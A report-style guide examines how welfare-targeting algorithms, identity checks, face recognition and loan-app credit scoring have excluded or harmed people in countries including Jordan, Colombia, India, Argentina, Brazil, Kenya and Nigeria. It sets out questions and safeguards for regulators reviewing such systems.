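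Human Rights Watch found several rules that a statistical test of the formula alone would miss. The fund automatically rejects any family that has a car under five years old, and any family whose business is valued at 3,000 dinars (about US$4,200) or more. The fund counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass on their citizenship. It therefore treats most families of women with foreign husbands as households of one, which lowers their ranking and limits them to the minimum payment of 40 dinars a month.

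Another rule makes the data less accurate by preventing applicants from declaring living expenses more than about 20% above their income. The fund introduced it because many people were reporting high expenses and no income. But Abdelhameed, who earns 250 dinars a month in an Amman coffee shop, has expenses of about 460 dinars and can declare only 300. Some applicants inflate their income to get past the form's error message. If the stated income is higher than the formula's estimate, the fund uses the stated figure, so the false answer that the form forced them to give counts against them.

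Proxies can also make poor families look better off than they are. Higher electricity use lowers a family's chance of a transfer, although poor families may use more because their flats are badly insulated and their appliances are old. The fund replies that electricity is one small element among many, and that about a quarter of its beneficiaries own cars.

Human Rights Watch's evidence comes from 70 interviews, 45 of them with applicants, along with official replies and posts in Facebook groups. This is good evidence of how the rules work, but it doesn't show how often they produce wrong decisions. The fund withheld the full list of indicators and their weights, saying that they were "constantly changing", and cited a World Bank simulation in which the method approximated poverty well. Human Rights Watch asked the fund to publish the error rates, without which the public cannot judge either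 organization's account.

The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees on the programme, or about 930 appeals per employee. The fund says it responded to 98% of grievances, but a response may just repeat the refusal. One woman who appealed online was told that the decision stood, but not why.

*Technology and Human Rights* (2024), from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, lists similar programmes in Mauritania, Morocco, Iraq, Egypt and Lebanon. A reviewer in those countries could therefore reasonably start with the same questions.

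### Replacing one classification with another

Proxies also mean different things in different places, and Colombia accounts for this more than Kenya does. Its planning department uses a registry called Sisbén to sort households into four groups, from A (the poorest) to D (not poor), and each social programme sets its own cut-off. Kenya has one formula for towns and one for the countryside, while the registry's fourth version, Sisbén IV, divides Colombia into 64 zones, as Pabon explained in an official presentation. Surveyors record answers on mobile devices, and municipalities can report changes daily instead of monthly.

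Outsiders have been unable to test whether this works. The Karisma foundation noted in 2025 that the classification algorithm was confidential, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard say Karisma did its earlier study of Sisbén IV without the data or the code. The disclosure duties in Colombia's 2025 directive now give reviewers a firmer basis for requesting access.

The classification is sensitive to its inputs. Slides from the planning department (DNP) compare two versions of the data on the same 13.7 million households. One version puts 3.4 million in group A, the poorest, and the other puts 4.2 million there, a difference of about 733,000 households. The score is only part of the problem. *Equidad y transferencias monetarias en Colombia*, by researchers at the Universidad de los Andes, looks at people who were eligible for the program that was the country's main family transfer until 2023 but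 never got into it. It finds barriers to access that a better formula would not remove.

In 2026 Colombia began to replace Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry, which is supposed to classify people by their actual incomes. The government moved the start to 1 August (Pulzo, *Atención beneficiarios del Sisbén*, 2026). Within days families complained that the new registry had put them in a higher group although their incomes had not changed (Alexander, *Crece la incertidumbre por cambios en el Sisbén tras nuevo registro*, 2026). In September, after thousands of complaints, the government postponed Sisbén's withdrawal (Rios, *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?*, 2026). The transition was still under way in October (Ojeda, *Sisbén*, 2026).

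Rodríguez Rincón (2026) reported in *Sisbén* on 3 December that Amnesty International had examined why Colombia Mayor, a benefit for older people, and Renta Ciudadana, a payment to families, fail to reach many people who could receive them, and what part the Sisbén algorithm plays.

The complaints show why a government should run the old and new classifications side by side for some months, count the families that move across a cut-off, and visit a sample of them before anyone loses a payment. They do not prove that the new registry is less accurate, since some families may have been in too low a group before.

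### Linking records to find a disqualification

The Indian state of Telangana refuses people subsidised food if it finds a disqualifying fact, such as a car, a government job or a shop, rather than by predicting their consumption. Its system, Samagra Vedika, searches up to 30 databases for records that seem to belong to the applicant. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains that Samagra Vedika relies on "entity resolution", which uses machine learning to assess whether records in separate databases refer to the same person. Spellings of names and addresses vary, so the software has to accept inexact matches. A looser matching threshold misses fewer car owners but wrongly links more people to other people's cars.

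Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) reports that Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, was denied food benefits because the system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, wrongly claiming that her family's income was too high. They had been formally allowed to overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but officials did not have to write anything when they agreed with it.

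Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in person (The News Minute, *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*). People filed 491,899 applications for a check. By July the state had decided 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those decided.

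It would be wrong to apply the 7.5% to all the cancelled cards, because people who applied were probably more likely than others to have a good case, though some entitled families may have moved away, given up or never heard of the review. The 15,471 restored cards are under 1% of all cancellations, but they are only a minimum count of wrongful ones. If 7.5% of all applications succeeded, the number would be about 37,000. Officials who doubted Bee's evidence may also have refused other valid claims. The system only entered the food programme in 2016, as a pilot, so it cannot have caused every cancellation. None of these figures measures exclusion error, which would require a count of all the entitled families in the state.

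The government had said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. An official later described an improvement on a previous "efficiency rate" of 84%, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. A reviewer should ask what each number is a percentage of before accepting it.

The state refused to release the system's source code because the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it, so outsiders could not check how it worked. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty attempted an audit, was denied access, and in 2024 published its method and its human rights findings instead. Outside checks are more important because of an incentive that David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, pointed out. A state that has paid for such a system needs to show that it catches enough fraud, which encourages the state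 to accept more false matches.

Telangana is now extending the approach. In July 2026, South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) described plans for a card that would carry each resident's full welfare profile, with AI-based profiling meant to remove the "human interface" from welfare. That would remove the officials, the only people who could have noticed that Bee had no car. The Internet Freedom Foundation and ASEEM, which had helped Bee, asked the government to suspend Samagra Vedika, audit it, and restore benefits to the people it had wrongly excluded.

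### Entitled but unable to prove who you are

A family poor enough to qualify for benefits may still fail an identity check. Most documented cases come from India, where many benefits depend on Aadhaar, a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. *Fake ration cards or faulty Aadhaar data*, from the People's Archive of Rural India, describes a vegetable seller who stopped receiving rice in October 2016, after he linked his Aadhaar number to his ration card. His name disappeared from the card in his village, and his photograph appeared on another in a city more than 250 kilometres away.

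India's rural employment guarantee pays workers through the bank account linked to their Aadhaar number, so wages may fail to arrive if the link is missing, or go to an account the worker does not use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that LibTech India, a research group, has analysed tens of millions of these payments and broken down delays and rejections by caste. LibTech found little difference in speed or reliability between Aadhaar-based payments and ordinary bank transfers, which weakens the case for making Aadhaar-based payment compulsory. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) covers these account mismatches and an attendance app that requires two selfies a day before a worker gets paid.

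Food programmes have also started to use face verification. Since July 2025 India's Ministry of Women and Child Development has required it for take-home rations, which go to pregnant women, new mothers and small children. A woman whose photograph fails to match, or whose village has no signal that day, needs another way to collect the food.

The Reporters' Collective's *AI Series* reports that a family-ID database in the Indian state of Haryana recorded thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. The Pulitzer Center found that an 81-year-old woman named Devi went without hers for two and a half years. Her family never received a letter. An activist eventually checked an app, which gave the reason as "Death". Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* puts the number of ration cards deleted nationwide since 2020 at 24.9 million. Many of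 those deletions were no doubt correct, but a government that doesn't notify people is unlikely to find out which were wrong.

In Kenya, correct fingerprint matches have led officials to deny citizens identity cards. During droughts, some Kenyan citizens in the north-east, most of them ethnic Somalis and many of them children, registered as refugees to get food or schooling in the camps near their homes. When they later applied for a national identity card, their fingerprints matched the refugee database and officials refused them as foreigners. Haki na Sheria, a legal aid organisation in the region, estimates that at least 40,000 people are affected. Without the card they cannot register a phone or open a mobile money account, so they may also lose any aid that arrives by phone. More accurate fingerprint readers would not help them, because the mistake is treating an entry in the refugee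 database as proof of foreign nationality.

### What the alternative would do

These cases do not show that governments should return to their earlier methods. Telangana's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, argues that decisions used to depend on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. Similarly, according to a World Bank report quoted by Human Rights Watch, finance ministries like proxy means tests partly because a fixed formula is harder for politicians to manipulate in favour of their supporters. Yet nine of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed about Takaful believed that selection depended on connections. Human Rights Watch could not verify this, but using a secret formula evidently does little to persuade people that favouritism has ended.

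Local selection can also exclude people. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026) examines an earlier Kenyan health subsidy for which counties largely chose the beneficiaries themselves. Differences in the counties' methods and overstretched health volunteers contributed to exclusion. The study also reports worries that proxy means testing will exclude people and miss what communities understand by poverty. It recommends that communities check the lists of beneficiaries, which keeps some local knowledge without leaving the whole decision to one official.

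The best evidence in favour of automation comes from Togo. In 2020 the government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people in rural areas during the pandemic but had no social registry. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken and colleagues (2022) describe using satellite images to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of mobile phone users about their consumption and trained a model to predict it from phone records, such as the pattern of calls and mobile money transfers. The government sent money by phone to the people with the lowest predicted consumption.

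The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing recipients by district alone, which was the realistic alternative, but increased them by 9–35% compared with methods that would have needed a full social registry. These are relative changes, so if choosing by district left out 100,000 of the 200,000 entitled families in the earlier example, a phone model would leave out 79,000 to 96,000. If a proxy means test left out 88,000, the phone model would leave out about 96,000 to 119,000. Phone data therefore makes sense in an emergency, when a survey would take too long, but much less sense where a decent registry already exists. The phone model also misses people without a phone, and people may change how they use their phones once they know that money depends on it.

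Human Rights Watch would rather governments stop ranking people by poverty and pay everyone in a category, such as all children or all older people. Officials would then need to check little more than age. It cites an estimate that modest child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, under 1% of national income, rising to slightly above 2% by 2035. The World Bank replies that targeting stretches a limited budget further, which is arithmetically correct as long as the budget stays fixed. If the money for 200,000 full grants were split among all 1,000,000 households, each would get a fifth of a grant. If the money were targeted instead and the targeting missed 44% of entitled families, those entitled would receive 0.56 of a grant on average, although 88,000 of them would get nothing. The case for universal benefits therefore depends mostly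 on whether a government can raise more money, and partly on how much worse it is to leave a poor family with nothing than to give many families too little.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer judging such a system, with or without access to its code, can begin with these questions. A ministry that cannot answer them has not tested its system properly.

- What is the exclusion error among the poorest fifth, and what would a lottery, selection by district and the previous method have produced?
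- How many entitled families miss out because the formula misjudges them, and how many because there is no money for them?
- When did the survey behind the formula take place, and did it reach refugees, people without papers and the poorest settlements?
- Which facts disqualify an applicant automatically, and does the refusal name the fact and the database it came from?
- Who decided whether the system should err against the poor or in favour of the rich, and is that decision in writing?
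- Does anyone visit or call a family before its benefit stops, and how often do officials overrule the system?
- How many people appealed last year, how many won, how long did they wait, and did payments continue in the meantime?
- How many selected people could not collect their money or food because an identity check failed, and what can a clerk do for them on the same day?

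## Checking face recognition and the surveillance of citizens and refugees

A face check at a ration shop compares one person, who knows it is happening, with one stored photograph. Live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a list of people the police want to find. Most passers-by are not on the list and will never learn that a computer checked them. A reviewer therefore has to find out who is on the list, who put them there, and how often the software is wrong.

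### From a camera to an arrest

The police compile a watch list with a photograph of each person they are looking for. The software turns each photograph and each face the camera captures into a set of numbers that describes the face, then scores how similar each captured face is to each one on the list. Marval's *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022), a law firm's summary of a court case, explains that the software has to learn from examples when two images show the same person. If a score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system sends an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

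Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. With a detection rate of 90%, the system finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 1,000 false alerts. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 90 in 1,090, or about 8%. The supplier could still truthfully say that the software is right about 99.9% of people who are not wanted.

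The chance of a false match also rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list, because the software compares each face with every entry. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software for London's police in 2023, the false match rate was 0.017% with 10,000 people on the list and 0.002% with 1,000. The detection rate was 89%. The table applies those rates to the same invented crowd and assumes that all 100 wanted people are on both lists.

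| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rates | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| London rates, list of 10,000 | 89 | 170 | 34% |
| London rates, list of 1,000 | 89 | 20 | 82% |

Worse cameras or lighting should produce worse results. Large crowds also increase the number of false alerts. In Buenos Aires, the cameras covered the three main railway stations and an underground network with more than 1.3 million passengers a day, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Argentina* (2025). At the illustrative rate, that would mean about 1,300 false alerts a day. A commuter who resembles a fugitive could set one off every morning.

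### The Buenos Aires fugitive system

Buenos Aires launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019, and the head of the city government promised it would look only for fugitives. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) describes an automatic process that nobody monitored. The system took identity numbers from CONARC, the national database of arrest warrants, used them to fetch biometric data from the civil registry, and loaded the results into the software connected to the city's cameras. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), a ministerial resolution limited this use and required the city to destroy the data once a warrant lapsed.

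The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024) reports that police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola in 2019 as he was leaving a train station and accused him of a robbery hundreds of miles away, in a place he had never visited. The software had matched his face correctly. The police wanted another man with the same name, but the warrant database contained Ibarrola's identity number, so the registry supplied his photograph. He spent six days in custody. Neither a better algorithm nor an officer comparing the two pictures would have helped him, because both pictures showed Ibarrola. Biometric Update, a trade news site, cites a Wired investigation that found 140 database errors had led to police checks or arrests. A 2020 update cut the warrant database from 46,000 records to 33,000, which suggests that many entries were obsolete.

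That year ODIA, an Argentine digital rights group, challenged the system in court, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. They argued that such software tends to discriminate by race and that the city had not assessed its effect on privacy. The judge, Andrés Gallardo, first checked the system without technical testing, by asking CONARC whom it listed as wanted and the civil registry whose data it had sent to the city. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023) reports almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, more than twice the city's population. Amnesty International says the fugitive list had no more than 40,000 people on it. *Suspension of Buenos Aires’ Facial Recognition System* reports that the people queried included the president, the vice-president and journalists.

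In April 2022 Gallardo suspended the system, ordered raids on the monitoring centre and the security ministry, and had experts examine the equipment. In their July report, the experts established that someone had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the fugitive list into the search software, so the system could look for them without a court order, and that someone had deleted hundreds of records. Biometric Update reports that the local company Danaide won the contract six minutes after the city put it out to tender. Gallardo could not find out who supplied the algorithm, although Biometric Update had named NtechLab, a Russian company, in 2020.

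The city had Gallardo removed. His successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled on 7 September 2022 that the way the city had implemented the system was unconstitutional. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* points out that she treated privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. The collective right matters for mass surveillance because people who don't know a camera has scanned them are unlikely to sue.

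The appeal court upheld her ruling in April 2023 but did not find face recognition unlawful in itself. It allowed the city to restart the system once it had working oversight bodies, had investigated whether the system affected people differently according to their personal features, and had told the public how the system worked.

The investigation caused the most trouble. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that a court kept the suspension in place in February 2024 because the parties still could not agree on how to audit the technology. The contractor said it could disclose nothing because it only held a licence for another company's software. Abel describes three possible levels of audit. The shallowest compares inputs and outputs to look for bias, the second examines the data and its effect on privacy, and the deepest separates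 the system's modules and tests each one.

In October 2026 Abel reported that the suspension had ended on condition that the system can be audited, though the parties were still considering what kind of audit to do. The ruling also bars the supplier from training its own AI on the city's camera footage. The city now wants a different supplier, apparently the American company Clearview AI, and plans to load a profile only when a judge requests it, instead of automatically importing the whole warrant database. If the judges' staff check the identity numbers, this should prevent arrests like Ibarrola's.

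The city kept buying cameras during the suspension. The 2025 contracts that Amnesty International selected total nearly US$48 million, and the largest was for camera points and the equipment to process and store their images. Even while a court keeps the software switched off, the city can expand the camera network, which would make the software more powerful later.

### Searching recorded images

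Police can also search for a face afterwards, using a picture from a crime scene or a protest. Argentina's national security ministry bought a Clearview licence in October 2025 for US$33,500, without an open tender. A regulator that examines only large contracts would miss a purchase this small. Clearview says its database holds more than 70 billion facial images from public websites. The French data protection authority fined it €20 million, and the Dutch authority €30.5 million, for collecting such images without a valid legal basis.

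The best evidence for police use of face recognition comes from searches of this sort. In March 2024, officials from Argentina and nine other countries tried Clearview on 2,198 images and 995 videos of child sexual exploitation, hundreds of them from cold cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that they identified 29 offenders and 110 victims in three days, and that at least 51 victims had been rescued by June. Those are large benefits, though the published figures don't include the number of wrong identifications.

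Argentina's security ministry says its federal police use face recognition only on recorded evidence, in investigations under a court's authority, and that a specialist treats the match as one indicator. Amnesty International replies that searching recordings afterwards carries the same risks as live recognition. This claim seems too strong for the child-exploitation cases, where investigators looked for particular offenders and victims. It is much more convincing for protests, because footage of a crowd lets the police identify everyone in it.

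In Argentina, police drones could be used to help identify protesters. The then security minister said in September 2025 that the government's new drones were not meant for demonstrations, but television footage from March 2025 shows federal police flying a drone at a protest outside Congress. In a police video from February 2026, officers explain that the drones' zoom makes later face recognition easier. Some of the 21 people Amnesty International interviewed in Buenos Aires said they had cut back on protests or censored themselves because they feared being identified. Amnesty sought people with experience of protests, so the interviews do not show how many people surveillance deters, though they are evidence that it deters some.

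### Arrests in Brazil and police use in India

Brazilian police have used live face recognition in crowds much like the one in the example. During a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana in 2019, cameras captured about 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Pablo Nunes, a Brazilian security researcher, reported that these led the police to execute 18 warrants and arrest 15 people, so more than 96% of the alerts led to neither. Some of those alerts may have been correct, but the person disappeared into the crowd before an officer arrived.

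Nunes's research network counted 151 arrests based on face recognition in four Brazilian states that year. Where it could establish race, about 90% of those arrested were Black. This shows that Black people bear most of the risk when the police make a mistake, but it does not by itself prove that the software was biased. Over half the arrests took place in Bahia, where about four in five residents are Black, and the figure covers arrests rather than errors.

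In Rio de Janeiro in 2019, police detained a woman after mistaking her for a fugitive who was already in prison. In April 2024, officers in Aracaju led João Antônio Trindade Bastos out of a football stadium in front of the crowd, then found that he was not the man they wanted. The state governor then suspended the face recognition system. Amnesty International notes that Brazilian authorities report arrests at such events as successes, while civil society groups warn of systematic errors affecting Black and Indigenous people. Resolving this disagreement requires counting false alerts as well as arrests.

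In India, Delhi Police acquired face recognition to trace missing children, and it has cited a Delhi High Court order in a case about such children as its legal basis. The police told the court in 2018 that the software was 2% accurate. In 2019 the government put its accuracy below 1% and said it could not reliably distinguish boys from girls. The police also used face recognition after the Delhi riots of February 2020, although a court order about missing children is a weak legal basis for doing so. The home minister told parliament that the technology had identified more than 1,100 people.

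In 2022, Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation that it treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. Officers could also pursue people with lower scores if they found other evidence. The share of correct matches at a given score depends on the software, picture quality and database size, and has to be measured, so a score of 80% does not mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right.

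Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite audits from 2021 and 2022 in which commercial face services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces. These audits are now mainly of historical interest because the suppliers have since updated their products. The audits also followed *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of how well such services guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from finding someone on a watch list.

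Newer tests show lower error rates overall, but differences between groups persist in some products and at some thresholds. In the 2023 London test, false alerts did not differ significantly by ethnicity at the recommended threshold, but the system falsely flagged Black people more often when the testers lowered it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested algorithms from many countries and found that the best ones rarely miss a person in good photographs, but that false match rates still vary by sex, age and region of birth. Neither set of results can replace a test of the cameras, software and lists that an Indian police force uses.

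### City camera networks in Africa

African governments have mostly bought surveillance systems as whole networks of cameras, control rooms and communications equipment, often from Chinese companies and sometimes with Chinese loans. Nigeria agreed a contract worth about US$470 million with ZTE in 2010, which included cameras in Abuja and Lagos. Years later, many of the cameras did not work, and legislators asked what had happened to the money. Uganda's police bought a network from Huawei for about US$126 million.

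The evidence that such surveillance systems reduce crime is poor. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya covered by the network it had built with the telephone company Safaricom. In 2019, Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compared this claim with police statistics. They found a much smaller fall in Nairobi, and by 2017 reported crime there was higher than before the installation. The police figures don't isolate the effect of the cameras, because reported crime also depends on policing, the economy and how many victims come forward. A government could estimate this effect by installing cameras in some districts first and comparing them with similar districts that don't have them yet.

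The evidence of political use is stronger. In November 2020, protests broke out in Uganda after the police arrested Bobi Wine, an opposition candidate for president. The police said they were using the camera network to find suspects. Some suspects may have committed violent offences, but the same search could identify anyone who had come to support Wine. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents' communications, which Huawei denied. A regulator should therefore examine who can search the recordings and whether each search is logged in a way the police cannot alter.

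### Registering people who cannot refuse

A resident of Kampala can try to avoid cameras, but a refugee who needs food usually has to register with the agency that distributes it. Agencies take fingerprints, iris scans or photographs to prevent people from registering twice and to ensure aid reaches the right family. These aims are reasonable, but consent means little when refusing could leave someone without food. The data can also harm people later. Kenyan officials, for example, denied citizens identity cards because their fingerprints were in the refugee database.

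In Bangladesh, the danger to refugees came from the government they had fled. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi authorities jointly registered Rohingya refugees, who had escaped mass killings by Myanmar's army, and issued the cards they needed for aid. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the details of at least 830,000 refugees, including biometric data, so that it could assess who might return. Myanmar had agreed to accept only about 42,000 of them, or 5%.

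Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about the registration. All but one said nobody had told them their data would be used for anything beyond access to aid. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said staff had separately asked refugees whether they agreed to share their data with Myanmar, and had explained that they would receive aid either way. The interviews are too few to show how often staff failed to ask. But a separate question is a weak safeguard if the same official asks it during the same appointment, particularly if the refugee cannot read the receipt.

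It would be safer to register people for aid first, then ask about return on another day, in their own language, and record "no" unless they choose otherwise. An agency should also complete an impact assessment before it collects any data, because a refugee cannot change her fingerprints after a hostile government has obtained them. A national regulator may have little power to require this of UN bodies, which have legal immunities, but it can still control what its own government does with its copy of the data.

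### Misuse in rich and poor countries

The unacceptable-risk systems that Adams and colleagues recorded in 35 of 135 countries for the Global Index fall into seven categories, with an eighth for anything else:

- biometric surveillance
- misuse in criminal justice and law enforcement
- social scoring
- cyberattacks
- disinformation or influence operations
- weapons or other uses in armed conflict
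- discriminatory public services

The list includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with Brazil, India, Kenya, Myanmar and Uganda. Wealth and strong institutions evidently do not prevent governments from using such systems. The researchers used the EU AI Act's unacceptable-risk uses as a reference, but they checked only whether a government had deployed a system of the relevant type, not how much harm it caused. Readers can therefore infer little from the list about how many people were affected in each country.

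Argentina is missing from the index despite the Buenos Aires judgments, probably because the index covers only November 2023 to September 2025. The courts had already suspended the system by then, and the national ministry bought its Clearview licence a month after the period ended.

### Bans, warrants and strict limits

Amnesty International wants governments to ban biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, as well as face databases built from images taken indiscriminately from the internet. The argument for a ban is that live recognition has to search everyone to find a few people, and that the police control most of the evidence of misuse. The rules in Buenos Aires already limited searches to fugitives, but the city broke them, and only a lawsuit and a forensic examination revealed this. The argument against a complete ban is that it would also prevent searches like those that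 identified the 110 child victims.

The Argentine province of Mendoza set strict limits on face recognition in August 2026. Its decree allows the technology to be used for arrest warrants, to locate people and to check on house arrest under a court order, according to Yori's *Este es el decreto que reglamenta el reconocimiento facial en las cámaras*. A match counts only as a hypothesis, which the camera control centre and then the police must verify. Bertolotti's *Reconocimiento facial* adds that the decree forbids mass surveillance. These are sensible precautions, but a live camera still has to scan every passer-by, so the ban can only restrict what officials do with the results. Double verification also cannot catch an error like the one in Ibarrola's case, where the system matched the face correctly to a warrant record that was wrong.

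For a country with few inspectors, a ban on live face recognition in public places looks better than strict limits. To enforce a ban, the regulator would only need to check whether the police have the software and are running it, whereas strict limits require access to logs, regular tests and people who can interpret them. Even in Buenos Aires, which has experienced courts and determined civil society groups, the parties had still not agreed on an audit three and a half years after the appeal ruling. Under a ban, some fugitives will stay free for longer, and a government would have to judge how serious that is by the crimes on its own wanted list.

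Police can still be allowed to search recorded images when investigating serious crimes, if a judge approves each search and the police keep a log. This would preserve most of the benefit in the child-exploitation cases without scanning crowds. Searches of protest footage need a stricter rule, such as limiting each search to a particular person suspected of a specified violent offence.

If a government insists on live face recognition, it should keep the watchlist short, have a court official check every identity number, and delete entries when warrants end. The police should publish the number of scans, alerts, stops and mistaken stops. Each month, someone outside the police should compare the names loaded into the software with the current warrants, which a clerk could do with two spreadsheets.

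## Checking commercial systems: loan apps, platform work and chatbots

The court in Buenos Aires could send experts into the city's monitoring centre, but a regulator investigating a loan app may find only a download page and an email address, because the company keeps its staff, software and records in another country. Freedom of information laws rarely cover private firms. A ministry that depends on a foreign supplier at least has a contract with it, but the state usually has none with a lender, a delivery platform or a chatbot company.

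These companies rely on users' consent, which is often nominal. Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who had difficulty reading text on a phone. Only two could read a finance app's privacy policy and explain it. Twenty-eight did not recall an app ever asking for permission, and eight relied on a relative or shopkeeper to install apps, so someone else had probably pressed "allow". The researchers also examined 50 apps, most of them financial, and found that 40 asked for more access than their main function needed. They had chosen types of app known to be risky, so this result does not represent the whole market.

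The workers became much warier after they heard a spoken summary in Urdu and saw pictures of what could go wrong, such as a stranger tracking a family's home. But the pictures were deliberately alarming, and the researchers measured caution, not whether the workers could tell a safe app from a dangerous one. Someone who needs money today may also accept terms she fully understands, so a rule that forbids the app's access to her data protects her better than a clearer notice.

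To enforce such a rule against a foreign company, a regulator has to find something in the country that the company needs. A lender needs a way to pay out and collect money, a platform needs workers, and a chatbot needs an internet connection. Courts can sometimes act against a foreign company too. A Kenyan judge ordered Worldcoin, a foreign company that scans people's irises, to delete the data it had collected.

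### How a loan app scores a borrower

Lenders use phone data much as Togo's government did for its emergency cash, but their models predict repayment instead of consumption. Lenders train a model on past loans with known outcomes, using proxies from those borrowers' phones, such as how regularly they buy airtime, whom they call, and the text messages that confirm mobile money payments. The app then estimates each new applicant's chance of default and uses it to refuse the loan or set a loan limit, often within minutes.

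The proxies do help predict default. The economists Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen tested phone records from a South American telephone company and found that the fifth of customers their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it rated safest. This is useful to a lender, but many people in the riskiest fifth would have repaid.

A lender can charge enough to cover the losses caused by a weak credit model. Suppose it charges 15% for a 30-day loan and recovers nothing from people who default. Before other costs, it breaks even when 13 borrowers in 100 default, because the fees from the other 87 roughly equal the money lost. The fee is equivalent to about 180% a year. If the lender can frighten late payers into paying, it has even less reason to check whether borrowers can afford the loan.

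Many loan apps frighten borrowers through their contact lists. The app copies the list when the borrower grants access, and if she pays late, collectors write to her relatives, friends and employer. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) reproduces a message telling a borrower's contacts that he was a criminal who had run off with the lender's money. It also cites reports of suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. Most people on these lists have never dealt with the lender, and none of them agreed to be contacted. The borrower's consent could not cover them, even if she had understood it.

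### What Kenya, Nigeria and India changed

Kenya began licensing digital lenders in March 2022, after complaints about high costs, debt collection and misuse of personal information. Its rules forbid lenders from using a borrower's contacts to chase a debt. According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), there were 252 licensed lenders in July, from more than 800 applications. Most of the other applicants had yet to submit documents and had not been refused. By May 2026 the licensed lenders had made 8.37 million loans averaging about 18,000 shillings (about US$140).

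Nigeria's consumer protection agency took the lead, replacing its 2022 interim rules with binding regulations on 21 July 2025. The regulations ban harassment and other predatory practices, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Nairametrics (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 100 million naira (roughly US$70,000) or 1% of turnover, and the agency can also have directors disqualified. The rules also cover "buy now, pay later" schemes and companies that pass customers to lenders, but Templars' *The FCCPC Sets Deadline for Registration of Digital Lenders* (2025) notes exceptions for firms the central bank licenses. Complaints about these firms may therefore belong with a different regulator.

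By January 2026 the agency oversaw 521 lenders, 457 of them with full approval, and had more than 100 apps on a watchlist, according to BusinessDay. Vanguard's *FCCPC Removes Defaulting Digital Lenders From Register* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew conditional approval from lenders that missed a 5 January deadline. BusinessDay also reports that harassment cases fell by 80% after the 2022 rules, though a count of cases misses borrowers who are too ashamed to complain.

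India's problem was mostly unlicensed lenders. Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100* reported that a working group at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, found in 2021 that 600 of 1,100 lending apps in app stores were illegal. The bank's current directions for non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) bar apps from accessing a phone's files, contact list and call log, even if the borrower agrees. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer. The lender must pay the money directly into the borrower's bank account, allow at least one day to cancel without penalty, and accept full liability for what its agents do. The liability rule is particularly useful against a foreign app, because the regulator can punish the Indian lender behind it.

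The Reserve Bank has also published a directory of lending apps since July 2025. Lenders submit the entries and the bank does not verify them, so a listing shows only that a licensed lender vouches for the app.

Google has removed far more loan apps in India than the government has blocked. It reviewed about 3,500 Indian lending apps and took down over 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023, according to Outlook Money and Outlook Business' *RBI Mulls To Set Up Digital India Trust Agency*. The government had blocked 87 illegal loan apps under its information technology law by December 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Government blocks 87 illegal loan lending apps under IT Act* (2025). NDTV's *Centre Blocks Over 3,700 Apps To Curb Cyber Fraud* (2026) gives a much larger official figure of 3,718 apps by June 2026, but it covers fraudulent apps of every kind.

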